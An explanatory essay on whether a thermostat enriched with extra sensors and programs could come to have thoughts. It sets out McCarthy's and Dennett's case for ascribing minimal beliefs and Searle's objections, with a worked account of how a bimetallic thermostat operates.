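# Whether a thermostat with added sensors would begin to have thoughts

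## What a thermostat does and what is being asked about it

A thermostat senses the temperature of a room and switches a heater on or off to keep the room near a chosen temperature. Since the late 1970s, philosophers and computer scientists have also used it as a test case for theories of the mind. It responds to its surroundings and acts to keep the room warm, roughly as a person does who feels cold and lights a fire, though few people suppose that it thinks as a person does. This similarity raises the question of whether a thermostat with more sensors, more things to do and more computing power would at some point begin to have thoughts. If it would not, then a thinking creature must have something that no amount of such additions would supply.

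In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), the computer scientist John McCarthy wrote that machines as simple as thermostats "can be said to have beliefs". The philosopher John Searle quoted this in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) and replied that the study of the mind starts from the fact that humans have beliefs and thermostats don't, and that any theory denying this is false. McCarthy kept the example, and in his *Notes on article for Psychology Today* (1983) he planned to elaborate the thermostat until it became hard to describe what is known about it without mental words. An enriched thermostat, in this sense, has more sensors, more information, more ways to act or more computing power than an ordinary one.

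### One cycle of heating

The sensor in an ordinary mechanical thermostat is a strip of two metals, often brass and steel, bonded face to face. Both expand as they warm, brass more than steel. According to the figures in UCSB Physics' *Bimetallic strip*, 10 centimetres of brass lengthens by just under 2 micrometres for each degree Celsius, and the same length of steel by a little over 1. The layers can't slide past each other, so the strip bends. Its free end moves much further than the difference in length, far enough to operate a switch.

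Makers usually wind the strip into a coil. One end is attached to the dial that sets the target temperature, called the set point. The other end hangs close to an electrical contact. As the room cools, the coil turns until its free end touches the contact, which closes the circuit and starts the heater. As the room warms, the free end pulls away and the heater stops. Engineers leave a gap, called the dead band, between the starting and stopping temperatures so that the heater doesn't constantly switch on and off. IEEE's *Thermostats* classes this arrangement as negative feedback because a departure from the set point causes a change that reduces the departure.

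A thermostat set to 20 °C might close its contact at 19.5 °C, turning the heater on, and open it at 20.5 °C, turning the heater off. If the room loses 1 °C an hour through its walls and the heater adds 3 °C an hour when running, the room takes an hour to cool from 20.5 °C to 19.5 °C. The heater then comes on and the room gains a net 2 °C an hour, so it gets back to 20.5 °C in half an hour. The cycle takes ninety minutes, and the heater runs for a third of it. On a colder night, the room might lose 1.5 °C an hour. It would then cool for forty minutes and warm for forty, with the heater running half the time.

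The heater runs more in cold weather because the house cools to 19.5 °C sooner. Someone who watched only the heater might guess that the thermostat measures the outdoor temperature, but no part of it does. The thermostat also has a very small amount of memory. At exactly 20 °C the heater may be on or off, depending on whether the room was last at the bottom or the top of its range, and the position of the contact is the only record of which.

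The same events can also be described in mental terms. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett sets out the version given by Daniel Dennett, the philosopher who has done most to defend this kind of description. Suppose the switch closes at noon in a room that has dropped below 65 degrees. On this account, the thermostat noticed the drop, wanted the room to be at 65 degrees, and acted on a thought about what closing the switch would do. The parties disagree about whether this account is true of the device or is a colourful way of talking about a coil of metal.

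### What it is for a state to be about something

A belief that the room is cold is about the room. Philosophers call this property of being about something intentionality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* distinguishes it from intending to do something. An intention to light the fire has intentionality, but so does a belief that the fire is out, or a fear that it will spread. Most things lack the property. Dennett and Haugeland's *Intentionality* (1987) gives the example of the number 7, which isn't about anything, although an idea can be about it.

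Franz Brentano brought the notion into modern philosophy in 1874. He wanted a criterion to separate the subject matter of psychology from that of natural science, and he proposed that every mental phenomenon is directed towards an object and that no physical phenomenon is. Someone who judges affirms or denies something, and someone who loves loves something. By "physical phenomena" Brentano meant colours, sounds and the like as they appear to us, not physical objects such as a thermostat's brass coil. Later philosophers took him to mean physical objects too, and on their reading his thesis implies that no merely physical device, including a thermostat, is ever about anything.

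A thought can also be about something that does not exist. Dennett and Haugeland give the example of a man who wants a two-ton diamond, although there has never been one. People have also believed in Poseidon himself, not just in the idea of Poseidon, which even nonbelievers can agree exists. An ordinary physical relation requires both things to exist, so a coil cannot touch a contact that isn't there. Brentano remarked on this contrast in an appendix of 1911, writing that the thinker must exist but "the object of his thinking need not exist at all". Crane, in *Brentano's concept of intentional inexistence*, shows that when Brentano used the phrase "intentional inexistence" in 1874, "inexistence" meant existence *in*, the object's being contained in the mental act. The puzzle about unreal objects had nothing to do with why he introduced the word, although many accounts treat the puzzle as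 his starting point and take the phrase to mean non-existence.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man's bag doesn't match his own list, the mistake is in the bag, but if it doesn't match the detective's list, the mistake is in that list. Beliefs are like the detective's list because they are supposed to fit the world, and desires are like the shopper's because the world is supposed to fit them. A thermostat's coil resembles a belief because its bend follows the temperature, and the dial setting resembles a desire because the heater brings the room towards it. When the room is at 15 °C and the dial is set higher, the setting is a temperature the room doesn't have, which is the closest the device comes to thinking about something that doesn't exist.

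Dennett and Haugeland also point out that what a person believes about a thing depends on how the person thinks of it. Tom may believe that Cicero denounced Catiline without believing that Tully did, even though Cicero and Tully are the same man. Similarly, a visitor who can't convert between temperature scales may believe that the room is below 20 °C without believing that it is below 68 °F. The thermostat is unlike a person in this respect, because nothing in its coil corresponds to one of these beliefs rather than the other.

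The dial stands for 20 °C only because a manufacturer printed "20" beside it. This is *derived* intentionality, which a thing has only because designers or users give it a meaning. In the same way, ink marks on a page are about Napoleon because people who have heard of him use those marks to talk about him. A state has *intrinsic* or *original* intentionality if it is about something regardless of how anyone uses or interprets it. On the traditional view, only minds have original intentionality, and making a machine cleverer does not change that. Dennett and Haugeland illustrate the view with an encyclopedia. If all its articles were put into a computer that answers typed questions, a naive user might think a person was answering, but the answers would still be about the world only because of the people who built and use the system. They say the same of a chess computer, whose makers gave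 it the aim of beating its opponent. They don't accept the view themselves, and call it a persuasive theme rather than an argument.

### Belief and experience

Whether a thermostat could believe that the room is cold is a separate question from whether it could feel the cold. A state involves experience, also called phenomenal consciousness, if there is something it is like to be in it, in Thomas Nagel's phrase. A toothache is an example. The belief that 5 is a prime number has intentionality, meaning that it is about something, but many philosophers doubt that there is anything it is like to hold it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most of them would say that explaining intentionality does not yet explain experience. Someone can therefore hold, without contradiction, that a thermostat with added sensors has beliefs about the temperature but feels nothing, or that it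 has some faint feeling but no beliefs.

Some philosophers connect representation with consciousness. Searle argued in later work that a state is mental only if it is available to consciousness, so a device that could never be conscious could never have beliefs. Fred Dretske and Michael Tye instead explain experience as a kind of representation, so on their view a device with the right representations would have experience. Both are substantial claims that need their own defence. Without one of them, knowing what a device represents doesn't settle whether it feels anything.

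### The argument that additions never produce thought

The case against the enriched thermostat comes down to three premises:

1. A plain thermostat has no thoughts.
2. Additions give it only more of what it already has.
3. More of what is not thought is not thought.

Therefore an enriched thermostat has no thoughts, however much its makers add.

"Thoughts" here means beliefs and other states that are about something. A parallel argument about experience would need its own premises. The three premises entail the conclusion, so anyone who thinks that an enriched thermostat could have thoughts has to reject at least one of them.

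McCarthy rejects premise 1 because he is willing to ascribe a few beliefs to a plain thermostat. Dennett also rejects it, because he counts anything as a believer if we can usefully predict its behavior by treating it as a rational agent. *Dennett's Ark*, in the London Review of Books, notes that he sometimes includes even a thermostat. Searle accepts all three premises as long as the additions are sensors, motors and programs. Critics who hold that thought differs in kind from any mechanism accept all three whatever is added. Bennett, Dretske and Jerry Fodor reject premise 2, each arguing that a particular kind of addition brings in something new. Anyone who believes that a large enough difference of degree can become a difference in kind would reject premise 3.

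Premise 1 looks the safest, but whether it is safe depends on what sort of fact a belief is. Dennett's *True Believers* contrasts two views. For a realist, asking whether someone has a certain belief is like asking whether he has a certain virus, because there is an objective fact inside him that observers can only guess at, with more or less success. On the view Dennett calls interpretationism, it is more like asking whether someone has style or talent. A realist can open the thermostat, find a coil and a contact, and report that it contains no belief. For an interpretationist, that inspection settles very little, because a belief, like a talent, is not something found by looking inside.

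Searle's restriction to sensors, motors and programs comes from his target, which he calls strong AI. This is the claim that a computer literally has a mind by virtue of running the right program. He can therefore accept that a machine might think and still deny that the right program is ever enough to make it think. He has no objection to weak AI, the use of computers as a tool for studying the mind. In his argument against strong AI, the Chinese room, a man follows a program for handling Chinese symbols but understands none of them.

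### Four meanings of "more complex"

Premise 2 covers every kind of addition, and the kinds differ considerably. A thermostat can be made more complex by giving it more inputs, such as a second thermometer outdoors and a motion detector in the hall, or by having it do more computation on the inputs it already has. For example, an electronic thermostat can calculate how fast the room is warming and switch off early to avoid overshooting. This added computation need not change what the device does, since many mechanical thermostats get the same result with what UCSB Physics calls an anticipator. This short wire gently heats the coil while the furnace runs, so the contact opens a little before the room reaches the set point.

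Adding behaviours is different from adding sensors, and it can take very little extra hardware. With a second contact on the other side of the coil's free end, the same strip will also run a cooling system in summer.

Changing a thermostat's internal organisation may not require new parts. Suppose a thermostat contains a thermometer, a clock and a motion detector. If each works its own switch, they are three small devices in one case. If instead they all contribute to a record of when the household is usually at home, and that record alters what happens when the thermometer reads 18 °C, the same parts form a different kind of system. Thermostats on sale already do something like this. IEEE describes models that infer when people are home and adjust their schedules accordingly, saving roughly 10 to 15 percent of the energy used to heat and cool a home.

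Someone may think that only one of these changes matters. Bennett's test is mostly about organisation. He considers an animal that seeks food in many different ways, in response to different sensory inputs, where no single chemical explanation covers just those pieces of behaviour. They belong together because the animal wants food and does what it thinks will provide it. A thermostat with a hundred thermometers all wired to one switch would be no closer to passing this test than an ordinary one.

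It is only roughly accurate to say that Searle's side holds that thought has an essence machines lack, while McCarthy's side holds that thought arises when a machine is complicated enough. McCarthy ascribes beliefs even to a machine as simple as a thermostat. The talk of essence comes from a defender of AI, Allen Newell, one of the founders of the field. Searle cites him for the view that the "essence of the mental" is the operation of a physical symbol system, a physical device that stores symbols and manipulates them by rules.

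Searle's own term is "causal powers", meaning what a physical system can bring about because of its physical make-up, whatever program it runs. Brains have the powers that produce intentionality, and he thinks an artificial machine with the same powers would think too. None of the four kinds of added complexity changes the material, so none of them impresses him. But he does not claim to know that only nerve cells will do. Martians might have minds and be made of different stuff, and he calls this "an empirical question", like whether something without chlorophyll could photosynthesize.

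## McCarthy and Dennett: a thermostat has minimal beliefs, and added sensors enrich them

McCarthy approached the thermostat as an engineer who wanted to write programs that could deal with people and with other programs. A program that plans trips, for example, has to work out what the travel agents and the airline's reservation computer know. This led him to ask when it makes sense to ascribe beliefs to a physical system, including one whose workings we fully understand, whereas philosophers had asked how beliefs reduce to physical states.

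### When to ascribe a belief

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy distinguishes between legitimate and useful ascriptions of belief to a machine. An ascription is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine that it would express about a person. It is useful when it helps us understand the machine's structure, predict what it will do, or repair it. He thinks ascribing beliefs to a thermostat is legitimate but hardly useful, because anyone can follow how a thermostat works without mentioning beliefs. Such ascriptions help most when we know very little about how a system works inside.

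McCarthy gives several reasons for ascribing beliefs to a program even when we have its complete text. We usually can't observe its state at a given moment. We could simulate it, but the simulation might run a billion times too slowly. A repairer can also diagnose a fault as a false belief, and then look only at the part of the program that produced that belief. All of these reasons come from limits on what people can find out and calculate. Dennett uses his Martians to ask whether a being without those limits would have any reason to speak of beliefs.

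An ascription also has to tell us something. In his *Notes on article for Psychology Today*, McCarthy points out that "The dog wants to go out" is informative because the dog doesn't always want to, and that it leaves open what the dog will do about it. He compares this to a computer that wants more paper in its printer. "Wants more paper" covers cases that "is out of paper" doesn't, since the computer may ask early, because it expects a long job or because the competent operator is about to go off duty, and it may be wrong about how much paper is left.

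McCarthy ascribes mental qualities separately, so a machine may have beliefs but no sense of humour, or beliefs about a room but none about its own beliefs. He refuses to answer anyone who says that a machine has no mental qualities unless it also does some further thing. This matters for the thermostat because most people who deny that it has beliefs are thinking of the other things that believers do.

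### Two kinds of definition

McCarthy thought that mental terms had resisted definition because philosophers' methods of definition were too weak. He proposed two new ones.

A *definition relative to an approximate theory* gives a term its meaning within a simplified account of a system, and the term is no more precise than that account allows. In McCarthy's example, two ski instructors disagree about why a pupil fell. One says he wouldn't have fallen if he had bent his knees, and the other says he wouldn't have fallen if he had put his weight on his downhill ski. After watching a film of the fall, they agree that it was the knees. They can settle the matter because they share a theory of skiing in which a skier can change how he bends his knees without changing where he puts his weight. They don't have to imagine a whole world in which the pupil skied differently.

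Suppose a theory describes part of the world with three quantities, x, y and z, which determine a fourth, u = f(x, y, z), with f(1, 1, 1) = 3 and f(2, 1, 1) = 5. If x, y and z are all 1, then u is 3, and within the theory u would be 5 if x were 2, because the theory lets us change x while holding y and z fixed. In the world itself, raising x to 2 might also raise y to 3, and then u might not be 5.

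McCarthy calls a machine's output a deliberate action if the output would have been different had the machine's intentions been different. If we describe a thermostat's setting and its reading separately, we can say what it would have done with a different setting. For example, when the room is at 18 °C and the setting is 20 °C, the heater comes on, but it would have stayed off if the setting had been 16 °C.

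He also sketches how an approximate theory T′, with states s′, relates to a detailed theory T, with states s. Whenever T′ applies to the world in state s, which McCarthy writes as atp(s, T′), some state s′ corresponds to s:

∀s (atp(s, T′) ⊃ ∃s′ corr(s, s′))

Some quantities have the same value in both theories, so f₁(s) = f₁′(s′) when s and s′ correspond. But T′ may also contain quantities that have no counterpart in T. McCarthy warns that a useful concept such as deliberate action may therefore "seem to vanish if examined too closely". If belief is such a concept, an engineer who describes the thermostat's coil atom by atom will find no belief in it, but this is not evidence that it was wrong to ascribe belief to the thermostat.

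The other method, *second-order structural definition*, starts from a table that lists which sentences a machine believes in each of its states. McCarthy writes B(s, p) to mean that the machine believes sentence p when it is in state s. He thinks that no single formula could produce the right table for every machine in every environment, so he offers a way of judging a proposed table instead. He writes β(W, M, B) to mean that B is a good account of belief for machine M in world W. A good account fits our ideas of what such a machine would believe, whether or not the beliefs are true. His main criteria are:

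- The beliefs include sufficiently obvious consequences of some of the others.
- New beliefs come from old ones by reasoning, or from observation or messages, and they don't change too quickly.
- The beliefs are as consistent as possible.
- The machine does what it believes will achieve its goals.
- If the machine makes assertions, it believes them, unless it has some reason to lie.
- The table contains no more beliefs than it needs to account for what the machine does.

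When more than one table passes, McCarthy counts the machine as believing p only if all the reasonably good tables agree that it does. He admits that his criteria are vague, but he doubts that two very different tables will often do equally well, and he compares the problem to breaking a cipher. If each letter stands for another, a very short message such as XQZ could mean CAT or DOG, but a codebreaker almost never finds two sensible readings of a whole page.

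### Three beliefs and a goal

*Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* lists three possible beliefs in its simplest table for a thermostat. If the thermostat is set to 20 °C, with a dead band of one degree either side, it believes "The room is too cold" below 19 °C, "The room is too hot" above 21 °C, and "The room is OK" in between. McCarthy also ascribes to it the goal that the room should be OK. He says he does this partly to provoke people who regard such talk as sloppy.

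The table meets McCarthy's criteria fairly well. The beliefs are consistent, come from observation, and lead to action that serves the goal, although the thermostat does no reasoning. The preference for a short table rules out other beliefs. We could add that the thermostat believes, in every state, that Wellington won the battle of Waterloo, but this would explain nothing more than the three sentences do. McCarthy says the thermostat has no opinion about Waterloo, or even about whether the heat is on. By the same preference, a stone has no beliefs, since it doesn't change or do anything.

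McCarthy also says that the thermostat needn't understand the concept of being too cold. The sentence "The room is too cold" has parts, but its structure belongs to our language, not to the device. His claim is therefore only that three states of the device correspond to three English sentences in a way that passes his tests. Searle could accept this and still deny that the device believes anything.

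McCarthy admits that the benefit of ascribing beliefs to a single thermostat is modest, but it grows when we consider all thermostats together. A brass-and-steel coil and an electronic chip measure temperature in quite different ways, but we can ascribe the same three beliefs to thermostats that use either one.

McCarthy gave an example from his own house, where one thermostat upstairs and another downstairs controlled the flow of hot water, and a third controlled the furnace. One day it was too hot upstairs because the downstairs controller had tried to turn off the flow and couldn't, as a valve had stuck. McCarthy had guessed that either the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was too cold there, or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was too cold. He noted that the system had no way of knowing about the failure. A more advanced one would know whether its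 attempts had succeeded, report failures and adapt to them. Such a system is already an enriched thermostat, with beliefs about a new subject, the results of its own actions.

McCarthy (1983), in *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines*, begins with the instructions for an electric blanket. They warn the owner not to put the control on a radiator, where it will "think" the entire room is hot and make the bed too cold. On a cold window sill it will make the opposite mistake. Most people could understand the blanket without the word "think", but McCarthy supposed the word would help some of them. In his notes he wrote that the manufacturer could have left off the quotation marks.

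McCarthy also explained why such a trivial example is worth considering. If we only talked about sets with one member, we would not need the idea of number. But we also count larger sets, and the number system works best if it includes one and zero. Similarly, nobody would have invented the concept of belief for thermostats alone, but a general theory of belief should include them as its simplest case. In this analogy, the thermostat corresponds to one and a stone to zero.

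Adding parts to a machine doesn't by itself justify ascribing more beliefs to it. In a note to *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy writes that it is hard to ascribe beliefs or goals to cars, even though they are more complex than thermostats, and that the same is perhaps true of a computer's hardware without its program. An added part matters only if it strengthens the case for ascribing further beliefs. Unlike a heavier casing, a sensor for the valve that McCarthy's heating system couldn't monitor would do this.

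As machines become more complicated in this way, it gets harder to avoid describing them as having beliefs. When a computer's operating system doesn't run someone's job, the system may not know that he wants to run it, or may think his account is out of money. The programmer who wrote the system might be able to translate these statements into facts about the computer's memory. The user usually can't, so he has only the mental description.

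### Dennett's three stances

McCarthy thought that Dennett's early work expressed views very similar to his own, though he suspected that Dennett gave chess programs too much credit. The programs' beliefs were almost all about particular positions, and they could not represent general facts, such as that backward pawns are weak. McCarthy was interested in which beliefs we should ascribe to which machine, while Dennett wanted to know what it is to be a believer.

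Dennett begins with three ways of predicting what something will do. In the *physical stance*, we find out what the thing is made of and what is acting on it, and apply the laws of physics. A cook does this to predict what will happen to a pot left on the burner. In the *design stance*, we assume that the thing will do what its makers designed it to do. We can tell when an alarm clock will ring by looking at its face, without knowing whether it contains springs or silicon chips. That assumption is no longer safe if someone pumps the clock full of liquid helium, and we have to go back to the physical stance.

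The *intentional stance* treats the thing as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe and want, given its place in the world and its purpose, then predict that it will act to get what it wants, given its beliefs. Dennett's rule is to ascribe to it all the truths that bear on its interests and that its experience has made available. False beliefs need a special explanation, which will usually rest on true beliefs. For example, a man may believe something false because he correctly believes that Jones told him so, that Jones is clever, and that Jones did not mean to deceive him.

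This strategy works on people almost all the time. It also works on clams, which won't relax their grip while they believe danger is near, and on a thermostat, which will turn off the boiler as soon as it believes the room is warm enough. Dennett admits that some of these cases look like jokes or metaphors, but he doesn't try to distinguish real believers from things we merely treat as believers. He says that anything whose behaviour the strategy predicts reliably and extensively is a believer in the fullest sense.

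This seems to allow us to attribute beliefs to everything. In a lecture, Dennett pointed out that his lectern could count as a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world, wants above all to stay there, and therefore stays put. He replies that treating the lectern this way gives us no predictive power we didn't have before, because we already knew it would do nothing and chose beliefs and desires to match. Assuming that a chess opponent is rational does help us predict their play, because they may have very many legal moves but perhaps half a dozen with anything to be said for them, and we can ignore the rest.

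A thermostat falls somewhere between the lectern and the chess player. Someone who treats it as wanting the room warm will correctly predict how its behaviour changes with the room, but an engineer can make the same predictions from the wiring. Dennett says we are free to adopt the stance or not, but whether it would succeed if we did is an objective fact. On his view, then, whether the thermostat has beliefs does not depend on whether a householder or an engineer is looking at it.

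### What the Martians would miss

The philosopher Robert Nozick put the objection in a stronger form. Suppose Martians arrive who are so good at physics that we are as simple to them as thermostats are to engineers. They can predict every movement on Wall Street days in advance by following the particles, without needing to think of a broker as wanting or believing anything. If being a believer depends on someone's needing the intentional stance, then we are not believers from the Martians' point of view.

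Dennett answers that the Martians would miss something real. Suppose they predict the exact motions of a stockbroker's fingers and vibrations of his vocal cords as he orders 500 shares of General Motors. He could have placed the order with any number of other movements, or another broker could have placed it for him, with much the same effect on the market. If the Martians don't see this, they have missed a pattern. Dennett compares them to a person who knows one spark plug in every detail but doesn't realise that different devices could do its job in the engine.

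Dennett then imagines a prediction contest in which a Martian and a human both watch Mrs Gardner answer the telephone. Her husband is coming home within the hour with his boss, and she asks him to pick up a bottle of wine. The human predicts that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle in it. The Martian predicts the same, but only after calculating the car's whole route, including the moment it slows and narrowly avoids a collision. If the Martian doesn't know about beliefs and desires, the human's success will look like magic to him. Dennett adds that the Martian must have those concepts anyway, because a being that theorises, predicts and communicates already treats itself as having beliefs and desires.

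Dennett's reply works well for stockbrokers but much less well for a plain thermostat, because it concerns patterns that are visible only from the intentional stance. The design stance is enough to describe the pattern that covers both brass coils and silicon chips, which is that the device is built to switch on a heater when the room is cold. A Martian who followed only the particles would miss this pattern, but we can see it without the intentional stance. A thermostat that bought its own fuel would come closer to having a pattern of the kind Dennett means. If its usual dealer closed, it would find another, and if the telephone failed, it might send a letter. These movements have little in common except that they are all ways of getting fuel.

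### The enriched thermostat, step by step

Dennett calls the plain thermostat about the most degenerate case of a believer that could hold our attention. "Going along with the gag", he first grants it half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on. This is more generous than McCarthy, who gave it no opinion about whether the heat was on. Dennett then takes most of this back, because the thermostat has no concept of heat or of a boiler. We can say only that it can believe that something, A, is too F or too G, and that if it wants A to be more F it should do K.

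The letters have no particular meaning because the same mechanism could do other jobs without any change inside it. If we connect it to a float and a valve, A becomes the water in a tank, F becomes "full", and K becomes opening the valve. If we connect it to a speedometer and a throttle, it will control the speed of a train.

Dennett then gives the thermostat an eye that can pick out huddled, shivering people in the room, and an ear so that someone can tell it how cold it is. He gives it some geography, so that if it learns it is in Winnipeg in December, it can conclude that it is probably somewhere cold. He also has it choose the boiler fuel, buy it from the cheapest reliable dealer and check the weather stripping. These additions give the thermostat more ways to arrive at "A is too G" and more conclusions to draw from it.

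The table below shows how the additions narrow down what the device could be regulating. The tank and the train are Dennett's examples. The refrigerator is a harder case because it also keeps a temperature steady, with its switch reversed so that "too cold" stops the cooling. In each column, someone has replaced only the original sensor and switch to suit the new job. The eye looks into whatever space the device regulates.

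| What the device has | Heated room | Water tank | Train's speed | Refrigerator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original sensor and switch | Works | Works | Works | Works |
| An eye for shivering people | Works | Works, with nobody inside to see | Fails: speeds up when passengers are cold | Works, with nobody inside to see |
| An ear for reports of cold | Works | Fails: adds water when someone says that it is too cold | Already out | Works: stops cooling when someone says that it is too cold |
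| Geography and the date | Works | Already out | Already out | Fails: cools less in a Winnipeg December, though the kitchen is warm |
| Buying boiler fuel | Works | Already out | Already out | Already out |

Once geography is added, only the heated room remains of these four. Buying fuel would rule out other candidates, such as a room with electric heaters. Dennett explains the general point using models, which are ways of matching the device's symbols to things in the world so that everything it does still makes sense. A plain thermostat has a great many models. Each addition reduces the number until, for practical purposes, only one is left. Dennett says the device then has beliefs about heat and about this very room.

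Dennett credits McCarthy with the comparison to ciphers. The three states of a plain thermostat are like a three-letter message, which has many solutions, and each addition to the thermostat makes the message longer.

The enriched device's internal state also depends on its surroundings. A plain thermostat wouldn't register being moved to a different building or wired to a tank. The enriched device would in effect notice, because its eye and ear would detect unfamiliar things and its internal state would change to suit the new surroundings. Dennett thinks this is what people mean when they say that an organism represents or mirrors its environment. He attributes beliefs to a thing because the intentional stance works on it, and only then interprets some of its internal states as representations, based on the part they play in its behaviour.

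### "No magic moment"

Dennett concludes that there is "no magic moment" at which a thermostat turns into something that really represents the world. A plain thermostat's representation of the world is very undemanding, a fancier thermostat's is more demanding, a household robot's is more demanding still, and the series eventually reaches us. Because he rejects premise 1, Dennett can accept premise 2, that additions give the thermostat only more of what it already has. On his view, it already has a very small amount of belief, and additions would give it more.

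Dennett concedes that the differences of degree between a thermostat and a person are very great. Someone who understands the inside of a thermostat has learned very little about the inside of a person. Part of the reason is that adding ten percent more inputs, or ten percent more words to recognise, tends to multiply a system's internal complexity many times over. Even an eye that could recognise anything in the room, and not just shivering people, would require vast changes inside the thermostat. Programs built in this way soon overwhelm the largest computers, a problem Dennett calls combinatorial explosion. Brains have somehow solved it, and he thinks they must use some economical and extendable system of representation, perhaps resembling a language.

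So Dennett's enriched thermostat is much more than an ordinary thermostat with a few extra parts. This helps him answer anyone who finds it absurd that a coil of metal with a camera might think. But it also allows a critic to agree that the enriched device has beliefs and say that they come from its new internal organisation, which the plain thermostat did not have in any degree. Bennett takes a view of this sort. The argument from shrinking models explains how the content of a belief could become more specific by degrees, but it doesn't refute Bennett's view, because it rests on the assumption that the states of a plain thermostat are a minimal case of belief.

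### Changing the connections

The table depends on our replacing only the original sensor and switch. If we may replace everything, we can also replace the eye that detects shivering people. The eye sends the device an on-or-off signal, and a second float in the water tank could send the same signal. The enriched thermostat would then go on drawing its conclusions about A, F and G, and we could again interpret them as being about the tank.

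William Smythe, a psychologist at the University of Toronto, raised this difficulty in a 1980 commentary on Searle's article. He argued that a theory of how mental states are about things must first explain how those states are related to the world, and that a description of a computer's operations leaves that relation out. Users can connect a computer to an environment in any way they like without affecting its computations, and the relation between the two does not depend on any history of interaction. Smythe therefore doubted that a purely computational theory of intentionality was possible.

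Dennett accepts much of this. He holds that a thermostat's belief is about a particular boiler because a wire fastens it to that boiler, and he asks what other boiler we would want to say it was about. The same is true of people. When you believe that the boiler is on, your belief is about the one in your cellar because that is the one you actually deal with. So he agrees that computations alone don't settle what a state is about. (McCarthy considers a thermostat whose wires to the furnace have been cut and still wants to say that it knows whether the room is too cold, since this could help someone to repair it. Dennett's reasoning allows that too, because the sensor still works, but there would no longer be a furnace for its other states to be about.)

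Dennett and Smythe differ over what counts as a possible connection. Smythe asks only whether the computer could run the same program, which it could do in any environment, while Dennett asks whether the device would still work there. If we point the enriched thermostat's camera at an aquarium, its program will still run, but it will buy fuel based on images of fish. The more varied its signals are, and the more they have to agree with one another, the harder it is to find a second environment that supplies them all.

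Even a thermostat with many added sensors could be connected to something other than a real house. Someone could feed it every input from a computer simulation, and it would buy simulated fuel for a simulated boiler without ever going wrong. Dennett acknowledges that additions dictate a unique interpretation "practically (but never in principle)". He extends the point to people with Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth, a planet exactly like ours except in ways we can't detect. What people there call water, for instance, has a different chemical composition. If someone instantly exchanged you for your double, you would not notice, just as a plain thermostat can't detect whether it is regulating a room or a tank. But your Twin Earth must be a near-perfect copy of Earth, while almost anything could replace a plain thermostat's surroundings.

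A critic who thinks that a thought has one definite meaning in its own right will say that narrowing the possible interpretations can't supply that meaning, because more than one interpretation will always remain. Dennett thinks that people don't have meaning of that kind either, a claim he later defended with the example of a vending machine moved to Panama. If he is right, lacking such meaning doesn't distinguish the enriched thermostat from us.

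### Whether believers have to be rational

Someone taking the intentional stance predicts what a thing will do by assuming that it is rational, but people often aren't. The philosopher Stephen Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, argues that this leaves Dennett unable to describe ordinary mistakes. An ideally rational agent believes everything that follows from its beliefs and never contradicts itself. Stich imagines an astronaut who sends his craft into a spin. He can see that an asteroid is pulling on it, but he forgets to allow for this when he works out the setting for the controls. We understand this explanation, but we can't give it if we assume the astronaut is ideally rational, because such an agent wouldn't have forgotten.

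Dennett had suggested that when a prediction about someone's behavior fails, we look for something the person didn't know, or for an unusual desire, before we question his rationality. Stich thinks this gets our habits wrong. If a boy at a lemonade stand gives him two cents too little in change, Stich supposes that the boy isn't yet good at sums, not that he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or that he is a cheat.

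Stich also rejects the idea that evolution makes creatures rational enough for the assumption to be safe. Natural selection favours beliefs that help an animal survive, and some of these are false. An animal that falls ill after one meal may do well to believe that all similar foods are poisonous, if it has plenty of other food.

Dennett had allowed for some of this in *True Believers*, where he says that we start from perfect rationality and revise downward as circumstances require. On his account, when someone seems to hold contradictory beliefs or to be deceiving himself, there may be no fact of the matter about exactly what he believes, just as there may be no correct wiring diagram for an amplifier that has partly melted. This is plausible for self-deception, but less so for the boy at the lemonade stand, because there seems to be nothing unclear about what he believes. To revise downward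 in his case, we need to know which sums he finds difficult, and we can't work that out from the assumption that he is rational.

The same problem would arise with Dennett's own device. Suppose the enriched thermostat has stored the facts that it is in Winnipeg and that it is December, but fails to conclude that it is probably somewhere cold. A repairer would naturally say that it knows both facts but hasn't put them together. McCarthy's criteria permit this description because they require only that a machine believe some of the more obvious consequences of its beliefs. He also expected that we would sometimes have to ascribe inconsistent beliefs to machines and people.

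## Searle: added sensors and programs do not produce thought

McCarthy and Dennett both ask what we gain by describing a machine as having beliefs. Searle starts from human beliefs, and he thinks a thermostat has nothing of that kind, no matter how many sensors and programs its makers add.

### "The hunk of metal on the wall"

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle took McCarthy's remark about thermostats literally. If it were true, he wrote, "the hunk of metal on the wall" would have beliefs in exactly the same sense that we, our spouses and our children do. He asked his readers to think hard for one minute about what it would take to establish this. The thermostat's beliefs would need propositional content, which is what is believed, such as that the room is below 20 °C. They would need a direction of fit, meaning that they should match the world. They would also need conditions of satisfaction,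 the circumstances that would make them true. Searle added that beliefs may be strong or weak, anxious or secure, rational or superstitious. He concluded that the thermostat "is not a candidate".

Searle says that he asserts this without argument, since refuting McCarthy is not the aim of his article. His list of features doesn't provide an argument either. The three beliefs McCarthy ascribes to the thermostat have at least rough versions of the first three features, because each has a content and a range of temperatures that would make it true. McCarthy can also accept that a thermostat plainly has no anxious or superstitious beliefs and still say that it has beliefs, because he ascribes mental qualities one at a time.

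Searle argues that McCarthy's claim would be fatal to strong AI as a science of the mind. Such a science should explain how minds differ from thermostats and livers, and it can't if thermostats have minds too. Searle also insists that the difference must lie in the systems themselves. Otherwise anyone could choose to treat people as mindless and hurricanes as having minds.

In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980), McCarthy replied that he had never claimed that all machines, including telephones and light switches, have beliefs. He would ascribe beliefs to a system only when doing so is the best way to express what someone knows about it, which he thought was sometimes true of thermostats. For example, we might tell a child that she can fool the thermostat by holding a candle beneath it, because it will think the room is hot and switch off the furnace. The child already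 knows what it is to fool someone, so she can predict that the furnace will stop even though the room is cold.

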